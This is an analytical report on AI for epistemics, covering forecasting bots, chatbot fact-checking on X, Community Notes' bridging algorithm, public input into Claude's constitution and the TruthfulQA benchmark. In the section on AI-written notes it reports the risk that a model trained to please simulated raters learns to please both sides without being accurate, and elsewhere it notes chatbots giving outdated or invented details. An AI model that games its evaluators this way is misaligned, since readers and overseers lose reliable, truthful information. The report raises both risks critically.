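Top human and AI forecasters also do poorly on AI itself, repeatedly expecting slower progress than occurred. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. An outside project that improved such forecasts could be more useful than one that gained another few points on questions about car deliveries, if AI policymakers used the forecasts. De Neufville and Metaculus both now consider getting forecasts used a bigger obstacle than making them accurate.

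### If models outpace the scaffolds

In 2024, Ozzie Gooen, who runs the forecasting nonprofit QURI, set out the pessimistic case for outside projects. Gooen was optimistic about AI tools for better reasoning in general, but thought the most likely way for a project in this area to fail was to have no impact. If models improve much faster than scaffolds, the only useful work may be what large developers do. Companies will probably take the most obvious opportunities either way.

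The tournament results support part of this. Until 2025, a better model usually helped more than a better scaffold, and having a model reason more can still help as much as months of engineering. But the advantage of scaffolds became clear as models improved, because earlier models weren't good enough to make use of them.

Gooen also doubted that people would build great scaffolds to win less than $50,000. The spring 2026 tournament, with a prize pool of about that size, drew 111 bots from outside Metaculus, and the best of them came close to matching the Pros. He was too pessimistic, but the low cost of these scaffolds makes it harder for a nonprofit to claim that they needed its help.

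The best reply to Gooen is that a nonprofit doesn't have to build the forecaster. It can write questions, score the answers and keep the records, all of which stay useful after any given scaffold is obsolete. Metaculus began its series when GPT-4o was a strong entrant, and could use much the same method on GPT-5.1. Because the template bots hardly changed, anyone can see how much of the progress came from models. A company selling forecasts would struggle to provide credible evidence of this kind about itself. Developers may also find an outside test useful for improving their models.

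Test questions, human baselines, track records and communities of human forecasters last only if somebody maintains them. A resolved question can't fairly test a model trained after the answer came out, so organizers need a steady supply of new ones. ForecastBench's human baseline was two years old when its age became a main objection to the headline result. When a team puts a new model into its bot, the bot keeps its name but needs a new track record. Gooen warned that bots could drive people away from open forecasting platforms, which would also remove the human prices that simple models rely on.

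Tests need more questions as the gap between forecasters narrows. In spring 2026 the bots trailed the Pros by 1.25 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 either way. Shrinking that margin to the size of the gap would have taken roughly 830 questions, more than eight times as many as the Pros answered.

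## Fact-checking by general chatbots and by independent organizations

Fact-checkers have to establish what has already happened, whereas forecasters can wait for the event to show who was right. A fact-checker might trace a video to the street where someone filmed it. General chatbots can now do much of the reading and writing in this work, but they can't use evidence that nobody has collected yet.

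### From a claim to a published verdict

A fact-checking organization looks for claims worth checking in speeches, newspapers and social media posts. It then searches for earlier checks of the same claim, since false claims are often repeated. If it finds none, its staff gather evidence, decide how accurate the claim is and publish a verdict with their sources. They can also add ClaimReview, a standard set of tags that lets search engines and apps identify the claim and the verdict.

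Full Fact's AI tools focus on the first two steps, and its reporters still write the fact-checks. According to Full Fact's *Funding* page, the tools detect claims by key politicians, group them by topic and match them with similar claims in the media, on social media and in parliamentary records. Google supported the early work with three years of funding and seven developers who volunteered for six months.

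Other noncommercial systems have mostly automated the same two steps. ClaimBuster, from the University of Texas at Arlington, scores sentences by how much they need checking, and the nonprofit Meedan's Check matches messages from readers to earlier fact-checks. Researchers have also automated the later steps. An abstract reprinted by Human Progress describes a system that searches the web, handles images and video, and drafts corrections for Community Notes, the program on the social network X in which users write and rate notes on each other's posts.

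Grants have brought in far more money for Full Fact's tools than sales have. In 2024 a Google-backed fund gave £443,482 for them, while the largest listed sale was worth £93,474. Sales in 2023 came to £10,822. Few companies would therefore have built these tools to make money. However, a fact-checker could now ask a general model to do some of the matching that the tools do.

### Verification requests on X

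On X, anyone can tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies in public, so researchers can study the answers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots.

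In the first accuracy results, both bots did worse than professional fact-checkers. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 percent of the time. The gap almost disappeared in a later version of the paper. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites that version's figures for 188 posts, on which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time.

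This means Grok agrees with professionals about as often as they agree with each other. But the professionals agree on only three posts in five, so the test can't show whether a bot is better than they are. The two bots also gave opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, on 13.6 percent of the posts that both rated.

People seem to believe AI fact-checks. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that these checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to checks they knew came from Grok, but not to Perplexity's.

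More recently, Wack and Warren sampled 10 percent of the requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that used one of four set phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which suggests a total of about 8,000 a day. The median reply took 59 seconds. Only 30 percent of replies named or linked a source. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gave users little to check.

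Of the posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4 percent true. Professional fact-checkers seldom publish that verdict. It made up only 8 percent of verdicts across 39 organizations and about 118,000 checked claims. People who doubt an accurate post have therefore had almost no published fact-checks to confirm it, and a chatbot that answers them is mostly doing work that fact-checkers have not done. The 51.4 percent figure relies on Grok's own verdicts. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's true verdicts and 80 percent of its false ones.

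### How assistants answer news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on the largest test of general assistants on the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists rated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

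Overall, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant issue. That figure includes answers with missing or misleading attributions, and 31 percent had serious sourcing problems. The 20 percent with major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, are more relevant to someone checking a fact. EBU (2025) reported that Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

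Gemini did much better in an August 2025 audit of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Euronews (2025) reported that Gemini repeated false claims in 17 percent of its answers, compared with 40 percent for ChatGPT and 10 percent for Claude. The two rankings don't necessarily conflict, because an assistant can avoid falsehoods and still cite its sources badly. But neither shows which assistant is best at fact-checking.

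These results are for the assistants of 2025. The EBU has been looking for ways to continue its test on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In the meantime, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30 percent of answers had at least one factual error in a test ahead of the US midterm elections. That figure is approximate because Forum AI, a company, used AI judges that matched its experts' consensus 86 percent of the time.

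Full Fact started its own benchmark in 2026. Every day for ten weeks, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and that none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. Their recurring mistakes were subtler. They presented old figures as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

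Errors of this kind don't seem to have left voters worse off overall. Around one in eight British voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 election, and the UK AI Security Institute found little evidence that this made people less informed, according to AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*

### Published checks inside chatbot answers

Chatbots may get worse at fact-checking as independent fact-checking organizations shrink, because chatbots often get their answers from the checks those organizations publish.

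Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured how often chatbots use fact-checking sites as sources. They put 100 claims to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat through the ordinary web interfaces, with search switched on. At least one fact-checking site appeared among the sources in 89 percent of the chats with GPT-4o, 90 percent with GPT-5, 80 percent with Perplexity and 63 percent with Qwen. These figures are close to a maximum because the team took the claims from published fact-checks, so there was a fact-check to find for every claim.

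A citation also doesn't prove that the answer would have been wrong without it. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They had 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek rate more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated. They scored the models using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each of PolitiFact's verdicts, from true to outright false. Without outside sources, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, according to Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Web search helped only moderately. Giving the models PolitiFact's summaries raised the score from 0.27 to 0.90.

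That is a large improvement, but a summary of PolitiFact's check nearly gives away the answer. The experiment shows that models can use a fact-check when they have one, but not how they would do with equally good evidence from another source.

Full Fact ran a more realistic test. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 just before publishing the check and again afterwards. Full Fact (2026) lists 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and 6 after. For instance, several models said that an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair window was real, and all of them answered correctly once the check was online. Some corrected answers to other questions cited Full Fact by name. But after publication two Gemini models still described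 a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Grok fixed one mistake about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor.

The companies had reasonable objections. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the API rather than ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images. This matters a lot because 27 of the 33 errors before publication involved pictures or videos that the models may never have seen. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that when it retested the same claims, Gemini's website "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's checks were already online, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have done without them.

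Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so its list gives no error rate. It also had no control group. A model might have changed its answer because newspapers had covered the story by then, or because chatbots sometimes give different answers on different days. Full Fact could test whether its published checks caused the changes by blocking its site from the models' searches for a random half of the questions in the second round. If the models corrected themselves equally often in both halves, the checks didn't cause the corrections.

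When few organizations are checking claims, a chatbot can end up naming one of them often, as Grok did during the war in Iran. Factnameh, run by the organization ASL19, is the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network. It published 92 checks and investigations between the start of the war on February 28, 2026 and the ceasefire on April 8. Grok's replies named Factnameh 3 times the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 560 times over the whole period, in 17 languages, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Many of these replies concerned footage of a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Some posts had wrongly said the footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, but Factnameh had traced key footage to the school.

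Grok mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 40 days, which is few compared with thousands of requests a day. Most of Grok's replies name no source, so it may have used Factnameh more often than that.

### When primary sources are enough

A model can find the unemployment rate without a fact-checker if it can open the statistics office's release. Even in Vykopal's test, where every claim had a published fact-check, between 65 and 84 percent of the citations were to sites other than fact-checking sites. Of the 33 claims behind Full Fact's first round of errors, 27 were about a picture or video.

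Better models also use better sources. In GPT-5's slower thinking mode, the share of low-credibility sites among its rated sources fell from 2.2 to 0.4 percent. Web search helped the models in DeVerna's study less, but it is hard to match PolitiFact's scale exactly, and people don't need an exact match to learn whether a claim is roughly right.

This argument is convincing for statistics, laws and official statements. It is much weaker for a new video from a war, where the primary source may be the video itself and somebody has to work out where it came from. The argument also depends on what else a search returns. For claims about the war in Ukraine, Vykopal and colleagues found around 130 citations of disinformation sources, about three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. If fact-checkers publish less on such a subject, propaganda will probably make up more of what an assistant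 finds.

### Lost money and lost labels

Large technology companies have withdrawn much of their support for independent fact-checking since the start of 2025. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US program, which paid independent organizations to check posts on its platforms, but the program continued elsewhere. Full Fact (2025) explained at the time that its income from Meta depended on how much checking it did, and it still received £342,712 this way in 2025.

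Later that year, Google stopped showing fact-check labels, which relied on ClaimReview, in its search results. Fact-checkers had no warning, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust*. A Google spokesperson told the International Fact-Checking Network that the change was a "minor cleanup" that affected very few results and had no effect on traffic to the pages. Google didn't publish the tests behind this claim with the statement, and traffic figures leave out readers who learn the verdict from a label without clicking. Yet Google also paid Full Fact £154,131 in 2025 to improve the structured data in fact-checks, work that could still help AI assistants find them.

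Google then stopped funding some of the fact-checking organizations. UTS (2025) reported in July that Google had ended its support for AAP FactCheck in Australia. In October, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had cut or not renewed all of its funding for the charity. In 2024, more than £1 million of Full Fact's £2.9 million total income had come from Google or funds that Google supports.

Full Fact's income reached £3.05 million in 2025, slightly more than the year before, although payments listed under Google's name fell from about £849,000 to £360,000. Foundations and other partners made up the difference, and some of Google's money had arrived before the cut. Full Fact still eliminated 11 posts at the end of the year, about a quarter of the total, according to Press Gazette. Its head of public affairs, Mark Frankel, said a large new foundation grant wouldn't fill the whole gap.

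Full Fact thinks the companies made the cuts to please the Trump administration, which is hostile to fact-checking. If so, the cuts aren't evidence that chatbots have made fact-checkers unnecessary. Demand for fact-checking doesn't seem to have fallen either. In a survey described in Poynter's *Fact-checkers reached more people in 2025. That didn't help their finances*, 62 percent of organizations said their audience had grown.

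Nobody has yet shown that chatbots' answers got worse where fact-checkers lost money. If AAP now publishes fewer checks, researchers could test this by comparing chatbots' answers to Australian claims with their answers to similar claims from a country whose fact-checkers kept their funding. Some of the evidence may also be lost because fact-checkers block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A survey cited by ASL19 found that 14.6 percent of fact-checkers block them, and another 22.6 percent don't know whether they do.

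### How much independent checkers still add

Wack and Warren's data allow a rough estimate of how often professional fact-checks could inform Grok's answers on X. Of the posts for which they recovered an answer, Grok called 40 percent true, 38 percent false and 20 percent mixed. Professional fact-checkers rarely publish true verdicts, so they could have covered at most about 58 percent of these posts, and they surely covered far fewer. Community Notes appeared on 7 percent of the posts that Grok judged false. If professional checks were equally scarce, they would bear directly on just under 3 percent of all the posts, or a little over 200 requests a day. This estimate uses the 7 percent because nobody has measured the share that professionals checked, and a check wouldn't change Grok's answer every time.

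Fact-checkers probably add little to most chatbot answers. Substitution (*d* in the earlier formula) is already high for claims that an official document can settle, though a reader may still want a named organization to take responsibility for the verdict. For a new fake in a language with one active fact-checker, *d* may be close to zero for the first hours or days, when many people are asking about it.

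This second kind of work is growing. According to its annual review, Full Fact suspected AI in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated fakes made up nearly a quarter of everything the organization checked. Watermark checks like Gemini's may take over some of this work, within the limits described earlier.

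## How public-interest designs and tests enter large companies' products

A small project's designs, tests and staff can influence large products even after the project has lost its own users. They can then help people who have never heard of the project, as a fact-check does when it corrects a chatbot's answer.

This route is attractive because large products have so many users. The tool in the earlier worked example saved its users 50,000 hours a month at launch. A change that saved 500 million people one minute a month each would save about 8.3 million hours a month, so even a 1 percent chance of causing it would be worth more than the tool. But it is easy to make up a 1 percent chance. A funder who hears such a claim should ask whether the company would have made the change anyway, what was lost when the company adapted the idea for its product, and whether the company can withdraw the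 change.

### Direct and indirect work

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden separates direct from indirect work. Direct work tries to improve how AI finds and spreads information, for example by getting developers to publish what determines their models' answers. Indirect work uses demonstrations, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and arguments to convince other people that AI will soon be very good at finding things out, so that they invest in this ability and prepare for it.

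Finnveden thinks indirect work is much easier. The people doing it can measure whether a demonstration works, so they learn quickly. Their methods don't have to carry over to later models, and the benefit remains even if a richer company overtakes their organization, because the aim was only to "wake people up". Finnveden especially wants to reach frontier developers and governments, which will have the best access to powerful AI and will make many of the most important decisions.

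But he isn't sure a demonstration in one field would persuade anyone. People may judge AI by their gut sense of how smart a model is, by its scores on other tests or by how fast it is changing the world. He is only "somewhat" in favor of indirect work, and recommends the efforts with the most leverage, such as making sure good forecasting benchmarks always exist.

The doubt looks stronger in late 2026 than in 2024, because frontier developers now have their own research agents and hardly need an outsider to show them that AI can do research. An outsider is more likely to change their products by offering a design they haven't thought of or a test of a weakness they would rather not publicize.

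### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-documented product of this kind is Community Notes on X. The company, then called Twitter, started it in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be "helpful". But *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) recounts that contributors tended to favor notes by people on their own political side. A note could therefore succeed by pleasing one side.

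Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described Twitter's replacement. It uses matrix factorization, a method that online shops and film services use to guess what a customer will like. A rating counts as 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not. For each rater *u* and note *n*, the model predicts

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ (mu) is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
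- i_u is the rater's leniency. Some people approve of nearly everything.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's viewpoint, each a single number in the 2022 version. Their product is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, so it captures how much a rater likes a note for agreeing with them.
- i_n is the helpfulness that remains after the model has accounted for everything else. X uses this number to decide whether to show the note.

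The model uses only the ratings, with no information about who is on the left or the right. It adjusts all its numbers until its predictions fit those ratings. If some people keep approving of the same notes that others keep rejecting, the model puts the two groups at opposite ends of a line.

The model is also penalized for large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy on μ, i_u and i_n (0.15) as on the viewpoints (0.03). It therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as possible, and a note gets a high i_n only if people with different viewpoints call it helpful. In the 2022 version, X showed notes with an i_n of at least 0.40 and labeled those at −0.08 or below "not helpful". Notes in between needed more ratings.

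Suppose two notes have ten ratings each. To simplify the arithmetic, let μ be 0.2, let every rater be equally lenient (i_u = 0), and give raters on the left a viewpoint of +1 and those on the right −1. The values of f_n and i_n that best fit the ratings, with the penalties included, are as follows.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
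| Share of all ratings that are helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Passes the old 84 percent rule | Yes | No |
| Note's viewpoint, f_n | 0.51 | 0 |
| Note's own helpfulness, i_n | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Result under the new rule | Needs more ratings | Shown |

The model predicts a rating for note A of 0.2 + 0.29 + 0.51 = 1 from someone on the left and about 0 from someone on the right, so viewpoint explains most of the note's popularity. It predicts 0.79 for note B from either side, so viewpoint explains none of that note's popularity. If ten people on the left had rated note A and all approved, its i_n would have been only 0.13.

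The real system fits all the numbers at once, then drops some people and fits them again. It drops raters who matched the provisional result less than 66 percent of the time, along with authors whose notes did badly. In the pilot data, this removed about half of the raters. Those who remain count equally once the model has allowed for their viewpoints, so a rater who opens every source has no more influence than one who skims. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) treats this equal weighting as a weakness.

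Twitter tested the method on samples of its users before relying on it. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the old rule. Twitter used that survey to pick the algorithm, so the result probably overstates the algorithm's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26 percent. The new method's notes also seemed more helpful than the alternatives, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

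### How much came from Polis

Polis is open-source software from a small American nonprofit, and Taiwan's government, among others, has used it to consult the public. Participants write statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people by how they voted, then looks for statements likely to win approval both inside and outside each group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) presents Polis and Community Notes as examples of bridging-based ranking, which ranks content higher when people who usually disagree both like it.

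Polis existed for years before Birdwatch, and its supporters say Twitter borrowed from it. According to *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square* (2022), a proposal by people who built Polis, Birdwatch "builds on Polis' algorithms, methods and concepts". Audrey Tang, who championed Polis as Taiwan's digital minister, has called Community Notes "directly inspired by our work 10 years ago with Polis", in remarks published on Tang's archive. Press coverage in 2022 also named Polis as an influence.

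Twitter's staff give a different account. Wojcik and colleagues cite Polis briefly, as related work, and stress that their model places people along a continuous line instead of sorting them into groups. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview, the builders don't mention Polis. Keith Coleman, who led the project, traces the idea to late 2019 and gives Wikipedia as the example of what a crowd could do. Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, had previously built recommender systems, where matrix factorization was already standard. His team spent a lot of time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, but chose the bridging algorithm because it did best in tests on the pilot's data.

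So Twitter's team knew about Polis by October 2022, but neither of its accounts describes Polis as an influence on the design. Apart from statements by people with a reason to claim credit, the evidence is that Polis came first and the mathematics is similar. That is compatible with a large influence or none. My guess would be unreliable, but a funder could ask the builders when they first read about Polis and which versions of the algorithm they had tried by then.

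The influence of academics is much better documented. The University of Chicago placed a consultant, Emily Thai, inside the team and helped run an advisory board of researchers. The researchers advised starting small so that contributors could develop good habits before many more people joined, and Twitter began with 500 people instead of the usual 1 percent of users. Twitter had planned to show authors' names on notes but made the notes anonymous after contributors objected. Research also supported anonymity, suggesting that people speak more freely without peer pressure. Independent researchers had also shown that coordinated groups could abuse the 84 percent rule.

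Twitter would almost certainly have built some kind of crowdsourced notes without these people. It might well have found a bridging algorithm too, because its own data showed that simple voting was partisan and one of its employees knew the usual tools. The outside advice more plausibly changed how carefully Twitter introduced the notes, which may have determined whether people trusted them.

### Effects on reposting

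In Twitter's own randomized experiment, people who saw a note on a post were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost it. Later researchers had to compare posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) did this for 40,074 posts. Reposts fell by 45.7 percent and views by 14.0 percent after a note appeared, but by only 11.4 and 5.7 percent over the whole life of a post.

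The difference is mostly due to timing. If a note prevents 45.7 percent of the reposts that come after it appears but only 11.4 percent of all reposts, roughly three quarters of the reposts would have happened before it appeared. Getting notes to appear sooner could therefore do more good than making them more persuasive.

Other estimates disagree more seriously. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one research team first estimated a 61 percent average reduction in the spread of misleading posts, but later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. The same review cites research in which users gained followers and likes after receiving a note. The randomized experiment is the best evidence that notes change what readers do. Their effect on the total spread of falsehoods is less certain, and most false posts never get a note. In early 2026,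 notes appeared on only 7 percent of the posts that Grok judged false.

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) examined 437,396 notes and found that 30.2 percent of those displayed later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Some of these notes were probably wrong or out of date, so it was right to remove them. But Chuai and colleagues think the system is vulnerable to polarized rating, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) links the instability to a small number of very active raters.

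### Notes written by AI, and notes at Meta

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025. Anyone can now connect a program that drafts notes, but people still rate the notes under the same rules. In an April conversation published by TED (2026), Coleman and Baxter described a newer version in which AI writes a first draft when users request a note. In their example, the AI dated a video to 2017. Raters pointed out that the video came from Ukraine in 2022, and the AI rewrote the note. X can then use the corrections to train the AI.

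Coleman said that the number of notes showing on X had doubled in four months, though he didn't say how much of this was due to AI. Baxter also described training a model to write notes that would seem helpful to simulated raters from opposing sides. This could save a lot of time, but the model might learn to please both sides without being right. Human raters might not notice, because their role is to show whether the two sides agree on a note. X would need to check a sample of the notes against evidence that the raters hadn't seen.

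Meta copied the design when it replaced its US fact-checking program with notes in 2025. It said it would start from X's open-source algorithm, which is direct evidence of influence. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, a note appears only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. Tang makes a broader claim, that a "POLIS protocol" is now the default on X, YouTube and Facebook. This credits Polis for every later copy of X's algorithm, although it is unproven that the algorithm itself drew on Polis.

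Companies left out part of the design each time they adopted it. *Coherent Mode* proposed that Twitter choose topics openly, consult random samples of the population and panels of experts, and deliver the results to officials. Twitter kept the ranking and used it only for misleading posts. X has been testing a label for ordinary posts that people with different perspectives like, which may restore some of the wider purpose.

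Meta left professional fact-checkers out of its Community Notes program. Full Fact (2025) told Meta's Oversight Board that fact-checks are the third most common kind of reference in proposed notes on X, and that notes citing them get published faster. A company that uses Community Notes as a reason to stop paying fact-checkers may also cut off evidence that its note writers need. Early in its pilot, Meta also planned to evaluate notes for an unspecified time before publishing them, according to Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark*.

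### What X can still switch off

X's staff have no tool for promoting or hiding an individual note, unless it breaks the platform's rules. The company publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and check whether X has tampered with the results. But Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that X can take the whole system down. Elon Musk, who owns the company, said in February 2025 that he would "fix" Community Notes after notes had contradicted some of his own claims.

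If X did end the program, another platform could reuse the code for free, but it would have a harder time bringing over the contributors. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) counts 930,000 people who had written or rated at least one note, and the algorithm needs their rating histories to identify which people usually disagree with each other. A new platform would have to collect thousands of ratings before the algorithm could tell note A from note B.

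### Public input into Claude's constitution

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded to give the public more say over technology, worked directly with Anthropic on the constitution used to train Claude. The constitution was then a list of principles that the model used to criticize and revise its own answers. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to suggest rules for an AI and vote on them, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution", and Anthropic trained one small model on it and another on the company's own version.

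The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, according to the partners' report, *Collective Constitutional AI*. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Both were small research models, and the two organizations were testing their own idea, but the results showed that public input needn't make a model less capable.

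Part of the result reached a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it stated in its model report that the constitution now included a principle on respecting disability rights, and that the principle came from this research. Because Anthropic documented the source, readers don't have to infer the influence from dates. The participants had supported dozens of principles, but Anthropic reported adding only one.

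Anthropic might have consulted the public without this partner. The idea was popular at the time, and OpenAI gave out $1 million in grants for similar experiments the same year, with advice from Colin Megill, a founder of Polis. But it seems unlikely that Anthropic's staff would have added the same principle at the same time if the participants hadn't raised it.

The public lost its authority over the result. People voted on rules, but Anthropic decided which ones to use and could later change its mind. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff, that explains the company's reasoning to the model. Even if Claude still shows concern for disabled users, that concern is now very hard to trace to the 2023 votes.

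The project also influenced Anthropic through Huang, who later joined its research staff and has studied the values that Claude expresses in real conversations. A company can't remove what an employee has learned as easily as it can rewrite a document, but it decides what she works on. Her move also left the nonprofit to continue without one of its founders. The nonprofit has since run public consultations on AI in many countries, which may inform developers but don't bind them.

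### TruthfulQA in developers' reports

An outside test requires less of a company than a public constitution, since the company only has to run the test and publish the score. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021. It wasn't entirely an outside test, because Hilton worked at OpenAI. Evans was later one of the Ought directors who approved Elicit's sale.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that many people would answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model in 2021 answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, apparently because they had become better at repeating common misconceptions. This gave people reason to doubt that bigger models would fix the problem by themselves.

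Developers soon began to report their scores on the test. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In 2023, the reports on GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 included results from the test. So did the company Hugging Face's leaderboard of open-weight models, where a better score could bring a developer more attention.

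These reports show that companies used the test, but not that it made their models more truthful. The only evidence that it did is that scores rose after the test came out. OpenAI was already training models on human feedback to make them more helpful, and customers would have complained about false answers anyway. TruthfulQA probably did more to draw attention to the problem and let people compare models on it than to solve it.

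Readers of results tables could also easily take a number labeled "TruthfulQA" as a measure of honesty in general. A high score shows that a model resists popular misconceptions, but the model may still invent references, which had become a more familiar complaint by 2023.

By 2026 TruthfulQA had largely dropped out of leading developers' launch reports. Hugging Face removed it from its main leaderboard in 2024. In early 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could score about 80 percent on one multiple-choice version without using the questions, and an official corrected version was released. OpenAI had meanwhile published SimpleQA, its own test of short factual answers. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a test on which its own GPT-4o answered fewer than 40 percent of the questions correctly. But a developer that writes the test also decides which weakness to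 measure.

TruthfulQA remained useful for about three years, several times as long as a typical forecasting scaffold keeps its lead. This supports Finnveden's view that a good benchmark is a relatively durable investment. ForecastBench and AstaBench show that TruthfulQA's successors will need more upkeep to last as long.

A company can quietly stop reporting an outside test by leaving it out of its next results table. Finnveden would like independent evaluators to publish regular reports on how truthful popular AI systems are, including whether they give contradictory answers to different audiences. These evaluators could keep testing new models after the developers lost interest, as long as the developers still sold them access.

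## Relying on frontier developers for models and for access to users

A tool that runs on a developer's model stops working if the developer ends its access, whereas an outside test remains available even if a company ignores it. Most outside projects pay to use models from companies whose general assistants compete with them, and some now also reach their users through those assistants. The developers can therefore harm a project in several ways, often without meaning to.

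### How access to a model can fail

Developers charge by the token, which averages about three quarters of an English word, and they charge more for output (text the model writes) than for input (text it reads). In June 2025, Google raised the input price of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 15 to 30 cents per million tokens. It also merged the model's two output prices into one, which raised the price of output without reasoning mode from 60 cents to $2.50 per million tokens. Price cuts are more common than increases. In November 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of the price of the previous Opus.

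A developer can also limit how much a customer uses its models, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. In June 2025, the coding startup Windsurf said Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to look for capacity from other companies that host Claude.

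Frontier developers also retire models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers as a preview in February 2025, announced in April that it would withdraw it, and switched it off in July. Chatbot users can adapt to that in a day, but it is harder for a systematic review tool, whose accuracy was tested with one combination of model and scaffold. Elicit's screening recall may not hold for the same scaffold on another model, so Elicit has to repeat the test. A six-month review could also have half its abstracts screened by one model and half by its replacement.

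The developers' terms also restrict competing uses. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking a rule against using the service to build competing products or train competing models. Read literally, the ban on competing products could cover a research assistant, though Anthropic evidently sells to Elicit, which makes one. The ban on training is a more practical problem for a nonprofit that wants to train its own cheaper model on Claude's answers.

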